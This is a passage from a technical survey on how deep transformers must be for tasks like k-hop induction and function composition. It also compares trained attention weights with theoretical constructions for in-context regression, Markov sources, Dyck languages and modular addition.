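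A network could also take one hop per layer. After the second layer, each token's representation contains its one-hop answer. In later layers, each token attends to the token one hop away and copies the answer held there after the previous layer, so L layers cover L − 1 hops. All three algorithms are correct, but they differ in how many hops they can cover at a given depth.

### Evidence that the depth is necessary

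The main lower bound rests on a conjecture about *massively parallel computation*, a model in which many machines, each with little memory, exchange messages in rounds. Sanford and colleagues prove that such machines can simulate a small transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. Under the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, the machines need on the order of log N rounds to distinguish a ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. If the conjecture holds, transformers need depth proportional to log k for k-hop induction. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, describe conjectures of this kind as widely believed, but no one has proved this one.

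The bound also holds only when the number of heads times the embedding dimension stays below k<sup>1−ε</sup> for some positive ε, where k can grow as a fixed power of the input length N, up to about √N. The smaller networks that Sanford and colleagues trained have four heads and width 128, a product of 512, while k is at most 16. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a solution with fewer layers for any of them.

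Some weaker results need no conjecture. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention layer with k heads and no MLP cannot follow k + 1 hops. The proof encodes the parity of k + 1 bits as a chain of k + 1 hops, with each token depending on at most one bit. Sanford and colleagues also show that a recurrent network, which reads its input in order, needs at least k layers or a width on the order of N/k<sup>6</sup> to follow k hops. Doubling works in a transformer because all the tokens can compute their pointers at the same time.

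### Which depths learned which chains

Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with two to six layers. Each input had 100 tokens. The first was the number of hops, drawn uniformly from 0 to 16, and the other 99 were random letters from a four-letter alphabet, with no letter twice in a row. The network had to give the k-hop answer at every position. Training took 100,000 steps with 32 new strings per step, or 3.2 million in total. All the experiments ran on one laptop.

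The table compares the longest chain that each network of width 128 learned with the limits of the three algorithms.

| Layers | One hop per layer | Doubling, as in the proof | Faster variant | Longest chain learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 16 | 31 | 16 (the longest tested) |

The results match the proof's recursion at every depth. The three-layer network had an error of at most 1% for one and two hops, and its error rose quickly on longer chains. The two-layer network had an error of at least 10% on every chain longer than one hop. Sanford and colleagues say that the thresholds match their formula, but the formula allows three hops in three layers and seven in four. The match with the recursion is better evidence that the networks learned that particular algorithm than a match with the formula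 would have been.

Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, so the limits in the table apply only to networks of the original width. Sanford and colleagues suggest that wide networks may carry much of the string forward and do some of the computation in the MLP, since even the narrower networks have more coordinates than the string has tokens. The small alphabet also helps, because a hop moves back only three positions on average and a chain of 16 hops therefore covers about 48 tokens.

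The paper reports one network per configuration, so it doesn't show how often training succeeds. But the regular pattern across five depths is unlikely to be due to luck.

### What the attention heads looked at

Sanford and colleagues then compared the attention patterns with the lookups in the construction. For the six-layer network on a 16-hop example, they found heads that attended almost entirely to single tokens:

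| Layer | Where the construction attends | Where the trained head attended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The previous token | The previous token |
| 2 | One hop away | One hop away |
| 3 | One hop away | One hop away |
| 4 | Two hops away | Two hops away |
| 5 | Four hops away | Three hops away |
| 6 | Eight hops away | Eight hops away |

The mismatch in layer 5 matters a little because it affects which pointers are available to layer 6. After four layers of doubling, tokens hold pointers that reach at most four hops. A layer 5 head that attends to the token three hops away can therefore extend the reach to only seven hops, but the head in layer 6 needs a pointer to the token eight hops away. If the network is doubling, another of the four heads in layer 5 probably supplies that pointer.

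They scored each head by how closely its attention matched a j-hop lookup, with 1 for a perfect match, and averaged the scores over ten strings. In the four-layer network on four-hop chains, heads in layers 2 and 3 matched the one-hop lookup and a head in layer 4 matched the two-hop lookup, exactly as in the construction. On 16-hop chains, the same network got 61% of the answers wrong. A head in layer 2 still matched the one-hop lookup, but no head in a later layer matched any lookup well.

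Each trained network handles every k from 0 to 16 with the same weights, whereas the proof builds a separate network for each k. One head in the last layer of the six-layer network switched between lookups of one, three, five and seven hops, depending on the number of hops requested.

The six-layer architecture learned doubling from millions of strings, but from only 1,000 it seems to have learned a simpler correct algorithm that takes one hop per layer. Networks trained on 1,000 strings overfitted most of the tasks. On three-hop chains, however, the six-layer network did far better than the four-layer network, and its heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 all matched the one-hop lookup.

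All of this evidence is correlational. Sanford and colleagues did not switch off any attention heads or redirect them to other tokens to see whether the network's answers changed as the construction predicts. The attention patterns and the depth limits point to the same algorithm, so it is the most likely explanation, but the paper doesn't show that the answers depend on it.

### Why the end of a chain teaches so little

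Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, ask when gradient descent can find a doubling solution. Their task is *k-fold composition*, in which the input gives k permutations σ<sub>1</sub>, …, σ<sub>k</sub> of N elements and a starting element x. The network must also learn k hidden permutations π<sub>1</sub>, …, π<sub>k</sub>, which stay the same across all the examples. The answer is

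$$f_\pi(\sigma,x)=(\sigma_k\circ\pi_k\circ\cdots\circ\sigma_1\circ\pi_1)(x).$$

The hidden permutations represent knowledge stored in the weights. For example, a prompt might include the facts that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model also needs the fact that quarterbacks play football, which must already be stored in its weights.

A transformer with log<sub>2</sub> k + 1 layers can solve the task when k is a power of two. In its first layer, each token applies one hidden permutation and one given permutation. Each later layer joins two neighbouring stretches of the chain into one twice as long.

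Wang and colleagues use *statistical queries* to show that learning this solution can be hard. A learner in this model has no access to individual examples. It can only choose a function of the input and the answer and receive that function's average over the data distribution, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent is similar, because a gradient is an average over examples. With n examples, its random error is around 1/√n, so a signal smaller than that can't be distinguished from noise.

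For k-fold composition, the signal from an incomplete solution is tiny. Suppose a learner guesses permutations ρ<sub>1</sub>, …, ρ<sub>k</sub>, and its i-th guess gets a<sub>i</sub> of the N entries right. The paper calculates how much more often its answers are correct than random guessing:

$$\Pr[f_\rho=f_\pi]-\frac1N=\frac{1}{N(N-1)^{k-1}}\prod_{i=1}^{k}(a_i-1).$$

Let N = 5 and suppose that every guess gets two of the five entries right. With k = 4, the learner beats chance by 1/320, so it needs on the order of 100,000 examples to detect the advantage. With k = 16, it beats chance by about two in ten billion and needs around 10<sup>19</sup> examples. If any guess gets exactly one entry right, which is the average for a random permutation, the advantage is zero, even if all the other guesses are perfect.

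According to the theorem, any statistical-query learner that sees only k-fold examples needs either N<sup>Ω(k)</sup> queries or a tolerance of N<sup>−Ω(k)</sup>. Either requirement is exponential in k, even though about kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations.

Wang and colleagues describe the link to gradient descent as heuristic, because errors in the statistical-query model can be adversarial while those in gradient descent are random. The theorem also doesn't cover k-hop induction, because the rule there is always the same and a statistical-query learner could output it without making any queries. Training may still face a similar obstacle, since partly correct lookups may barely improve the final answer, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

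### Learning from short chains first

Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns the task if training starts with short chains and goes through lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes on the order of k<sup>4</sup>N<sup>6</sup> examples, which is polynomial but still large, about a billion for k = 16 and N = 5.

At the start, every token attends equally to all the others. In the first stage, the answer for element j of the i-th permutation is σ<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>(j)), and the token at place π<sub>i</sub>(j) of that permutation always holds this value. In the other permutations, its place varies randomly between examples. Averaged over many examples, the gradient therefore increases attention to the correct token, and one large step is enough for the first layer to learn the lookup. The second layer then uses the first layer's output to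 learn chains of length two, and so on.

Training on a mixture of all these chain lengths also works. An untrained layer outputs an unweighted average over all the tokens, which contains no information about the permutations, so the layer above it gets no useful gradient. The layers therefore learn in order, one per gradient step, even though the data contain long chains from the start.

The proof assumes part of the solution. It fixes the value matrices, which determine what each head copies, to the pattern in the construction and trains only the attention scores and the output stage. Wang and colleagues show that if the value matrices started at zero, their gradient would vanish too. The theorem therefore explains how training can find the right attention scores, but not the right value matrices.

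They also used Adam to train an ordinary transformer, with learned embeddings and MLPs, to follow chains of length four. It learned the task from 100,000 examples that mixed lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when every example had length four. This is the most direct evidence that mixing chain lengths matters, though it comes from a task with hidden permutations.

### A failure at two hops

Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers of width 256 on k-hop induction. They used the same four-letter alphabet and string distribution as Sanford and colleagues, but trained each network on only one value of k. The networks learned one hop at every length up to 256, but learned two hops only for strings of eight letters and did not learn three hops at any length.

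The one success at two hops may be memorization. There are only 4 × 3<sup>7</sup> = 8,748 possible strings of length eight, and the largest training set had 65,536 examples, so it would have included almost all of them.

The failure at three hops on these short strings is more informative. None of the five runs with the largest training set reached the required score, even though each possible string appeared about 60 times in training, so a lack of distinct examples can't explain the failure at this length.

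A lack of layers can't be the reason either. Taking one hop per layer solves three hops in four layers, and the four-layer network that Sanford and colleagues trained handled four hops at half the width. So the failure lies in training, and the two experiments trained their networks very differently:

| | Sanford and colleagues | Altabaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hops per network | 0 to 16, mixed | One value of k |
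| Scored answers per string | Every position | The last position only |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 2,048 |
| Strings per step | 32 | 256 |
| Distinct training strings | 3.2 million (1,000 or 3,000 in some runs) | 256 to 65,536 |
| Position encoding | Absolute | Rotary |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

They also measured success differently. Sanford and colleagues ignored positions with a null answer, while Altabaa and colleagues counted them and then corrected for the best constant answer. This difference might change a borderline result, but it can't explain a gap between four hops and one.

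### Whether mixed data explains the disagreement

Mixing shorter chains into the training data is a plausible explanation. It made the difference in the test by Wang and colleagues, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that chains of memorized facts generally require training that moves from short chains to long ones. Wang and colleagues also write that Sanford and colleagues found gradient training difficult on k-hop induction without shorter chains in the data. But the 2024 paper by Sanford and colleagues lists only networks trained on the mixture, so it doesn't compare training with and without shorter chains.

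Other results suggest that a network can learn something useful without mixing chain lengths in training, at least when its design favours repeating a step. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) trained networks only on 32-hop chains in strings of 256 letters and scored only the final answer. Looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, clearly outperformed shallow transformers, though this result comes from one seed.

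Mixing can even slow learning. In *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026), a looped model trained on one setting of a hop task learned it abruptly after about 2,750 steps and 700,000 examples. A model trained on a mixture of eight settings had learned none of them after a similar amount of training, with 128,000 examples per setting. The paper notes that the mixture may have needed more examples of each setting.

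Another possible explanation is that Altabaa and colleagues stopped training before a similarly abrupt improvement could occur. Their runs ended after 2,048 steps and about 524,000 examples, counting repeats. The two studies use different architectures, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but longer runs would be an easy check.

The number of scored answers is also a plausible explanation. Sanford and colleagues scored up to 99 answers per string and up to 317 million over a full run, roughly 600 times as many as Altabaa and colleagues. The number of distinct strings seems less important, because Sanford and colleagues got nearly the same results from only 3,000 strings, or about 176 for each number of hops. Even counting every position in those strings, that is around 17,500 labelled answers for each number of hops, far fewer than the 65,536 in the largest training set that Altabaa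 and colleagues used.

The position encoding could matter because the doubling construction copies positions from one token to another. An absolute encoding puts each token's position in its vector, where a head can copy it. A rotary encoding affects only the attention scores, so positions are harder to pass on. But a rotary encoding wouldn't prevent a network from taking one hop per layer, which requires only recognizing the previous token and preferring recent matches. Altabaa and colleagues also tried nine position encodings in their tests on longer strings, and no network followed two hops at every length up to 256. Those runs were even shorter, at 1,120 steps.

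No experiment has isolated the cause. A good first test would be to retrain the four-layer network of Sanford and colleagues on two-hop chains alone, changing nothing else. If it fails, mixing matters for k-hop induction too. If it succeeds, the next steps would be to score only the last position, and then to cut training to the number of examples Altabaa and colleagues used. These networks are small enough to train on a laptop, and training each version with several seeds would show which change makes them fail.

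## Comparing trained weights and attention with the construction

The attention patterns in the k-hop networks resembled the doubling construction, but directly testing which algorithm a network runs requires an experiment that changes such patterns. Comparing the trained weights with those in the proof is a stricter test. The weights have matched for some small networks that solve regression problems, if different weights that carry out the same algorithm count as a match.

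### Interventions with predicted answers

The experimenter first lists the quantities that the construction computes and where it stores them, then looks for each one in the attention patterns and in the vectors inside the network. Next, the experimenter replaces a quantity with its value from a run on another input and compares the network's new answer with the one the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

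Function composition in two standard layers is a good example because its two simple solutions do the lookups in opposite orders. For g = (2, 3, 1), h = (3, 1, 2) and x = 1, the right answer is 1.

| What the experimenter copies in | Answer if the last token looks up g(x) first | Answer if the table of g looks up h first |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer head output at the last token, from a run with x = 2 | 2 | 1 |
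| First-layer head output at position 1, from a run with g(1) = 3 | 1 | 2 |

Under each algorithm, one intervention should produce a specific wrong answer and the other should change nothing. This pattern is much more informative than a drop in accuracy, since almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy. Copying vectors from a real run also keeps them within the range that later layers have learned to handle, while setting them to zero may not.

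An intervention that doesn't change the network's output is weaker evidence, because a second head may hold a copy of the same quantity and the network can use that copy instead. Replacing the outputs of all the heads at that position together guards against this.

Strassen attention allows a finer version of the experiment, because its score is a sum of three dot products that can be replaced separately. In the construction for composition, a<sub>i</sub> · b<sub>j</sub> finds position x, b<sub>j</sub> · c<sub>k</sub> follows the pointer from there into the table of h, and c<sub>k</sub> · a<sub>i</sub> is zero. Taking only b<sub>j</sub> · c<sub>k</sub> from a run with g(1) = 3 should therefore change the answer from 1 to 2, and deleting c<sub>k</sub> · a<sub>i</sub> should have no effect. A trained layer might swap the roles of j and k, making a<sub>i</sub> · b<sub>j</sub> the unused product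 instead, so the experimenter should check for both arrangements.

### Removing the symmetries

The score between two tokens in standard attention depends on the query and key matrices only through their product:

$$q_i\cdot k_j=(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)=x_i^\top\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j .$$

If A is any invertible matrix, replacing W<sub>Q</sub> by AW<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub> by (A<sup>−1</sup>)<sup>⊤</sup>W<sub>K</sub> leaves the product unchanged:

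$$(AW_Q)^\top (A^{-1})^\top W_K=W_Q^\top (A^{-1}A)^\top W_K=W_Q^\top W_K .$$

Multiplying a head's query matrix by an invertible matrix A doesn't change its attention if the key matrix is multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. With queries of length 8, A has 64 free entries, so each head's query and key weights can vary in 64 independent directions without changing its attention. The same argument applies to the value and output matrices. A fair comparison therefore uses the query-key and value-output products rather than the four separate matrices.

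Heads can also come in any order. A layer with four heads has 24 equivalent arrangements, so the experimenter has to pair each trained head with the constructed head it resembles most. Adding the same amount to every attention score in a row doesn't change the softmax output either. Subtracting each row's mean from its scores removes this difference.

Attention that scores triples has fewer symmetries. In a Strassen score, if a is multiplied by A, then b must be multiplied by (A<sup>−1</sup>)<sup>⊤</sup> to preserve the first product, and c must be multiplied by A to preserve the second. The third product then becomes c<sup>⊤</sup>A<sup>⊤</sup>Aa, which equals c<sup>⊤</sup>a for all vectors only if A<sup>⊤</sup>A is the identity.

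| Mechanism | Score | Changes of basis that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | a · b | Any invertible matrix |
| Tree-attention | a · b + b · c | Any invertible matrix |
| Strassen | a · b + b · c + c · a | Rotations and reflections |
| Third-order | Sum of a<sub>l</sub>b<sub>l</sub>c<sub>l</sub> | Reordering the coordinates, and rescaling them by factors whose product is 1 |

The last two mechanisms also allow swapping the two partners, because exchanging the matrices that produce b and c, along with the two value matrices, only renames j and k.

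Some of the weights in a proof have no effect on the output. In the composition construction, the first coordinate of a<sub>i</sub> holds φ(i)², which completes the square (φ(i) − j)². That term is the same for every pair (j, k), so softmax removes it. A trained layer that omitted φ(i)² would give the same output.

In the paper by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, the formula for the score has a minus sign between the two squares, but multiplying out their vectors gives a plus. With the minus sign, the score would favour the wrong entries of h, so any comparison with a trained model should use the vectors.

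### How sharp the attention has to be

Even with the symmetries removed, a trained network's scores may be far smaller than the proof's. For tables of n = 30 entries, the composition construction scores the right pair n²/√6 ≈ 367 higher than the next best. The input has 2n + 1 = 61 tokens, so the head scores 61² = 3,721 pairs (j, k).

To see how large a gap is necessary, suppose in the worst case that all the other 3,720 pairs tie for second place, at a distance Δ below the right one. The right pair then gets

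$$\frac{1}{1+3720\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

of the attention. This is at least 99% when 3,720 e<sup>−Δ</sup> is at most 1/99, which means

$$\Delta\ge\ln(99\times3720)\approx12.8 .$$

A gap of 13 is enough whatever the other scores are. In the construction, the other scores fall off quickly, and only about four pairs tie for the second-highest score. Adding up the weights of all the pairs shows that a gap of 6 already gives the right pair 99% of the total weight.

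Training would be unlikely to widen the score gap from 13 to 367, because the gradient that reduces attention on wrong pairs shrinks along with that attention. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero, so beyond a gap of about 104, the wrong pairs get no attention and the scores receive no gradient.

This affects any comparison based on distance. Suppose a network's vectors are exactly the proof's, but shorter by a factor of 5.4 so that the gap is about 13. The difference between its query matrix and the proof's is 81% as large as the proof's matrix. A useless matrix of zeros would differ by 100%. By this measure, the correct network is almost as far from the proof as the matrix of zeros is, although the angle between its weights and the proof's is zero. It is better to compare directions first and then check separately that the gap is large enough.

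### Linear regression, where the weights match

The clearest agreement between trained weights and a construction comes from *in-context learning*, in which a network learns a rule from examples in its input without changing its weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) gave a one-layer network ten examples (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) of a linear function y = Wx and had it predict y for a new x. They used a new random W for each input sequence.

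Their construction carries out one step of gradient descent inside the layer. For N examples and the loss

$$L(W)=\frac1{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2,$$

a step of size η from W = 0 gives W = (η/N) Σ y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>. The prediction for a new input is then

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{new}}).$$

This has the form of an attention head without softmax, with query x<sub>new</sub>, keys x<sub>i</sub> and values y<sub>i</sub>. In the construction, the product of the key and query matrices is therefore the identity on the inputs and zero elsewhere. The product of the output and value matrices picks out y<sub>i</sub> and multiplies it by the negative of the step size, and the readout then reverses the sign.

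Without softmax, multiplying one of these products by any number s and dividing the other by s also leaves the network's output unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues fixed s by dividing the trained key–query product by the average of its diagonal. After this single correction, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones. The inputs had ten dimensions and the outputs one, so 121 entries in the two products can affect the prediction. The construction gives all of them once the step size is known.

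They also averaged the trained and the constructed weights and found that the resulting network had the same loss as either. This is a demanding test, because two networks can compute the same function even when averaging their weights produces a network that performs badly. For example, reversing the signs of both products doesn't change the predictions, but the average of the original and reversed weights is zero.

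The match held for inputs on a different scale from those in training. When the inputs were larger, the trained layer and the gradient step went wrong in the same way.

Softmax makes the comparison harder. For small scores, e<sup>z</sup> is about 1 + z, so a softmax head adds an unwanted constant to each attention weight. One softmax head could not match gradient descent. Two heads did much better because the second subtracts the constant and the off-diagonal entries of the two key–query products nearly cancel. The heads resemble the construction only when summed, so comparing them one at a time would have missed the resemblance.

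### Why training ends there

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proved that weights of this form minimize the loss for one layer without softmax. When the n examples have standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the best layer takes one gradient step of size n/(n + d + 1).

The step size comes from a short calculation. If S is the average of x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>, one step of size η turns the true weights w into ηSw. Since S averages to the identity and S² to (n + d + 1)/n times the identity, the expected squared error is proportional to

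$$1-2\eta+\eta^2\,\frac{n+d+1}{n},$$

which is smallest at η = n/(n + d + 1). With ten examples in ten dimensions, that is 10/21, so the layer deliberately stops about halfway.

When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the minimum is no longer plain gradient descent. The layer multiplies the gradient in each direction by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k},$$

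where λ<sub>i</sub> is the variance of the inputs in direction i. For two directions with variances 4 and 1 and ten examples, the factors are about 0.20 and 0.63. A trained layer with these weights would fail a comparison with plain gradient descent even though it had learned the best possible rule. The target of the comparison has to be the optimum for the actual training data.

A theorem about the minimum doesn't show that training reaches it. Ahn and colleagues report that Zhang and coauthors proved later in 2023 that training does reach it for one layer. For deeper networks, the theorems by Ahn and colleagues mostly identify points where the gradient is zero, which training may or may not reach.

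### Logistic regression with softmax

A 2026 proof covers softmax attention and classification. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider examples x<sub>i</sub> with labels y<sub>i</sub> = ±1 and combine them into vectors z<sub>i</sub> = y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>. A classifier θ has the loss

$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}.$$

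Dividing its negative gradient by the loss itself gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)}=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}}{\sum_l e^{-\theta\cdot z_l}}\;z_i ,$$

which is exactly a softmax head with scores −θ · z<sub>i</sub> and values z<sub>i</sub>. One layer therefore performs one step of *normalized gradient descent*, in which the gradient is divided by the loss, with no approximation error.

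Half of the entries in this construction's key–query matrix can take any value. They multiply parts of the example tokens that are zero at first and identical across tokens in later layers, and identical contributions don't change the softmax output. Two networks could therefore differ in all of these entries and still produce the same output for every input.

Zhang and Cao then prove that gradient descent from all-zero weights converges to weights close to the construction, provided the number of examples grows at least as fast as d². Throughout training, the two matrices keep the constructed form and only two numbers change, while the free entries stay at zero because they start there.

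The network learns this algorithm from a teacher that takes a plain gradient step, without dividing by the loss. Zhang and Cao suggest that transformers may discover algorithms different from the one that supervises them. A less surprising explanation is that a softmax head of this form always divides by the loss, so it cannot copy the teacher exactly. On Zhang and Cao's training data, the loss at the starting classifier is nearly constant, at about e<sup>σ²/2</sup> for inputs of variance σ², so dividing by it amounts to changing the step size. The learned step size is indeed close to the teacher's multiplied by e<sup>σ²/2</sup>. The two algorithms would give different results on data where the loss varies more.

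### When training ends somewhere else

Changing the first token of each sequence can be enough to stop training from reaching the construction. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies a single attention layer without softmax that predicts the next vector in a sequence. (A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that itself runs an optimization algorithm.) Each sequence follows the rule x<sub>t+1</sub> = Wx<sub>t</sub>, where W is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1. In the construction, the layer estimates W with one gradient step on the earlier vectors and applies the estimate to the latest one.

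Training converges to the construction from a suitable initialization if the coordinates of the first vector are independent and symmetric around zero, as with Gaussian noise. Products of different coordinates then average to zero, so the gradients of all the off-diagonal weights also average to zero.

If the first vector is always (1, 1, …, 1), those products no longer average out. Zheng and colleagues prove that the off-diagonal weights have nonzero gradients at the construction, so training cannot end there. In their simulations, training ended at dense matrices with strong diagonals, which they interpret as a preconditioned form of gradient descent. When they blocked the off-diagonal gradients, training again reached the construction in their theory. An earlier paper had found only the case that matches the construction because it assumed diagonal matrices.

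Trained weights can match the construction and still fail at the task. When the first vector is Gaussian, the weights match, but the predictions are on average only a fifth of the true values. For long sequences, training settles on an overall factor equal to the ratio of a coordinate's fourth moment to its sixth, which is 3σ⁴/15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²) for a Gaussian. The estimate of W contains the coordinate's square, which averages σ², so multiplying by this factor leaves one fifth. A single gradient step is too weak for this distribution, but it works perfectly when the first vector has only one nonzero coordinate, of fixed size.

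### Starting points that contain part of the answer

Many convergence proofs start from weights that already have much of the constructed form. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) prove in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* that a layer without softmax can learn to take many gradient steps by writing out each intermediate estimate and reading it back. The layer has two matrices of size 2d + 2. At the start, both are zero except for one d × d block in each and a single entry, which the proof fixes at its constructed value of −1.

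For d = 10, this means that 767 of the 968 weights start at zero, as in the construction. The two remaining blocks start as symmetric matrices with the same eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues already have the right signs. The proof shows that the zero weights stay at zero and that the two blocks converge close to the constructed values. This convergence is not trivial, because the loss is not convex and the blocks have to reach the right values together. But the proof does not establish whether a network with random initial weights would find the same solution.

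A weight can stay at zero during training even when zero does not minimize the loss. For example, the loss (u² − 1)², with a single weight u, has zero gradient at u = 0, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, but after any small disturbance it moves toward 1 or −1. A proof that irrelevant weights remain at zero does not by itself rule out this kind of instability.

*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* goes further and removes the irrelevant blocks from the network, so that attention depends only on positions. It describes fixing some parameters in this way as common in theoretical work. It also includes a check that other papers could copy, which trains the full network on the same task and finds that the blocks the proof leaves out barely move from their initial values.

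After proving convergence from a diagonal initialization, Zheng and colleagues ran a similar check by repeating the experiments with small Gaussian initial weights. The matrices again became diagonal, with different diagonal values but the same test results. Unlike the diagonal initialization, the all-zero one that Zhang and Cao use gives no information about which blocks matter, although it is still far more symmetric than a random one.

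### Solutions that theorists had not written down

Training sometimes does better than the known construction. Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with several layers on linear regression, and these beat the same number of plain gradient steps. A looped network that applied one layer twice corrected the inputs along the way, multiplying them by I − γXX<sup>⊤</sup>, where the columns of X are the inputs and γ is an additional number. This evens out the directions in which the inputs vary, so the next gradient step makes more progress. Gradient descent with this correction matched the trained network once γ and the step size were fitted, and the trained and constructed weights could again be averaged. With five separate layers, averaging failed even with the simple correction for scale, because rescaling one layer affects the next.

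A *Markov source* of order k generates random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the last k symbols. If every sequence has its own probabilities, the network has to estimate them as it reads. The natural method is to find every earlier occurrence of the last k symbols and count which symbols followed. The known two-layer construction used k heads in its first layer, one to copy each of the last k symbols, and earlier experiments seemed to confirm that the number of heads had to grow with k.

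In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained for longer and used networks with only one head per layer. Two-layer networks learned sources of order 4, and three-layer networks learned sources of order 8, the highest order they tried. They then looked for a construction that would explain these results and found one for any order k that uses three layers with one head per layer.

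The construction's first layer packs the last k symbols into one vector, with weights 2, 4, 8 and so on from the newest symbol to the oldest. For example, with two symbols, a and b, and k = 3, the history "a b b" becomes (8, 6), with 8 for the a and 4 + 2 for the two b's. Every history gets a different vector, because each whole number has only one binary representation. The second layer does the same for the history one step earlier, and the third compares the two vectors.

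In that comparison, an ordinary dot product can score a wrong history above the right one. The history "a a a" becomes (14, 0), and its dot product with (8, 6) is 112, while the dot product of (8, 6) with itself is 100. The construction therefore uses layer normalization, a standard step that rescales vectors, to give every vector length 1. The wrong history then scores 0.8 and the right one scores 1. The constructions without normalization need a depth that grows with log k if they use a single head per layer.

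The construction shows that a small network can represent the solution, but not that the trained networks use it. It also has three layers, so it cannot explain the two-layer network that learned order 4. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a two-layer, single-head network with only attention cannot find matching histories of length 4 if the first layer's attention pattern depends only on positions. The trained two-layer network had other components, which presumably helped, but the paper gives no construction for that network.

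A trained network could also use weights other than powers of two. Powers of three give every history its own vector too, as do weights that favour the newest symbol instead of the oldest. A good test would therefore check whether all k symbols can be recovered from the first layer's output, and whether changing one of them there changes where the last layer attends.

### One task, several correct algorithms

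If a task has several correct algorithms, as k-hop induction does, a mismatch with one construction says little.

With nested brackets, the attention pattern can be almost uninformative. In a bounded Dyck language, brackets of several types nest correctly up to some maximum depth, and the task is to predict which closing bracket may come next. The obvious solution attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Another attends equally to every position. In this solution, each opening bracket contributes +1, and each closing bracket −1, to a coordinate for its type and depth. In the prefix "( [ ] {", the square brackets cancel, which leaves the curly bracket as the deepest. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen et al., 2023) proved that one layer's attention can be nearly random in a network that solves this task, and found very different patterns in networks trained in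 the standard way.

Modular addition, which asks for a + b modulo m, has two solutions that look alike from the outside. Both place each number on a circle, at the angle wa with w = 2π/m. The first multiplies coordinates to add the angles:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb .$$

The second only averages the two points. The horizontal coordinate of their midpoint is

$$\frac{\cos wa+\cos wb}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\;\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2},$$

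and the vertical one has the same second factor. The midpoint therefore lies along half the required angle, or directly opposite, and doubling the angle gives the answer in both cases. Zhong and colleagues found both algorithms in trained networks and named them in the title of their 2023 paper, *The Clock and the Pizza*. Small changes to the architecture or the initial weights determined which one a network learned.

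For odd m, both algorithms are right on every input, so they can be told apart by their confidence but not by their accuracy. The signal is equally strong for all pairs in the first algorithm, but in the second it shrinks with the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), because the midpoint of two nearly opposite points is close to the centre of the circle. For m = 59 and a single frequency, the midpoint for the pair 0 and 29 is only 2.7% as far from the centre as the midpoint for the pair 0 and 0. Plotting a network's confidence against a − b would show the difference without inspecting its weights, although the difference would be less sharp in a network that combines several frequencies.

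## Telling a failure of learning from a limit of representation

When a trained network fails a task, either no weights of that size solve it or training missed the ones that do. Four checks help to separate these explanations, and they work best in this order:

1. Load the construction's weights into the code used for training, with the same number format and layer normalization. If the network gives wrong answers, the construction doesn't fit this architecture, and a limit of representation remains possible. If it gives right answers, suitable weights exist, and any failure at that size lies in training.
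2. Train from those weights, then from copies with random noise of increasing size. If the network drifts away from the exact weights, either the training loss favours another solution or the steps are too large, and a smaller learning rate will show which. If it recovers from small noise but not from large noise, the solution is stable but hard to reach from far away. If it cannot recover even from tiny noise, the solution is extremely narrow or is not a minimum at all.
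3. Compare accuracy on the training examples with accuracy on new ones. If both are low and the first check succeeded, the optimizer is at fault. If only the accuracy on new examples is low, the network has too little data or has learned a shortcut.
4. Change the number of steps, the seeds, the amount of data and the width, one at a time. Width should come last, because it affects both what a network can represent and how it trains. On Match3, for instance, a wider standard layer did worse than a narrower one that it could have copied.

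The noise in the second check matters because constructions contain many exact zeros, and training may leave those zeros unchanged even if they don't minimize the loss. Even if every run fails, only a lower bound that applies at the network's actual size can establish a limit of representation.

### A parity network that works at every length

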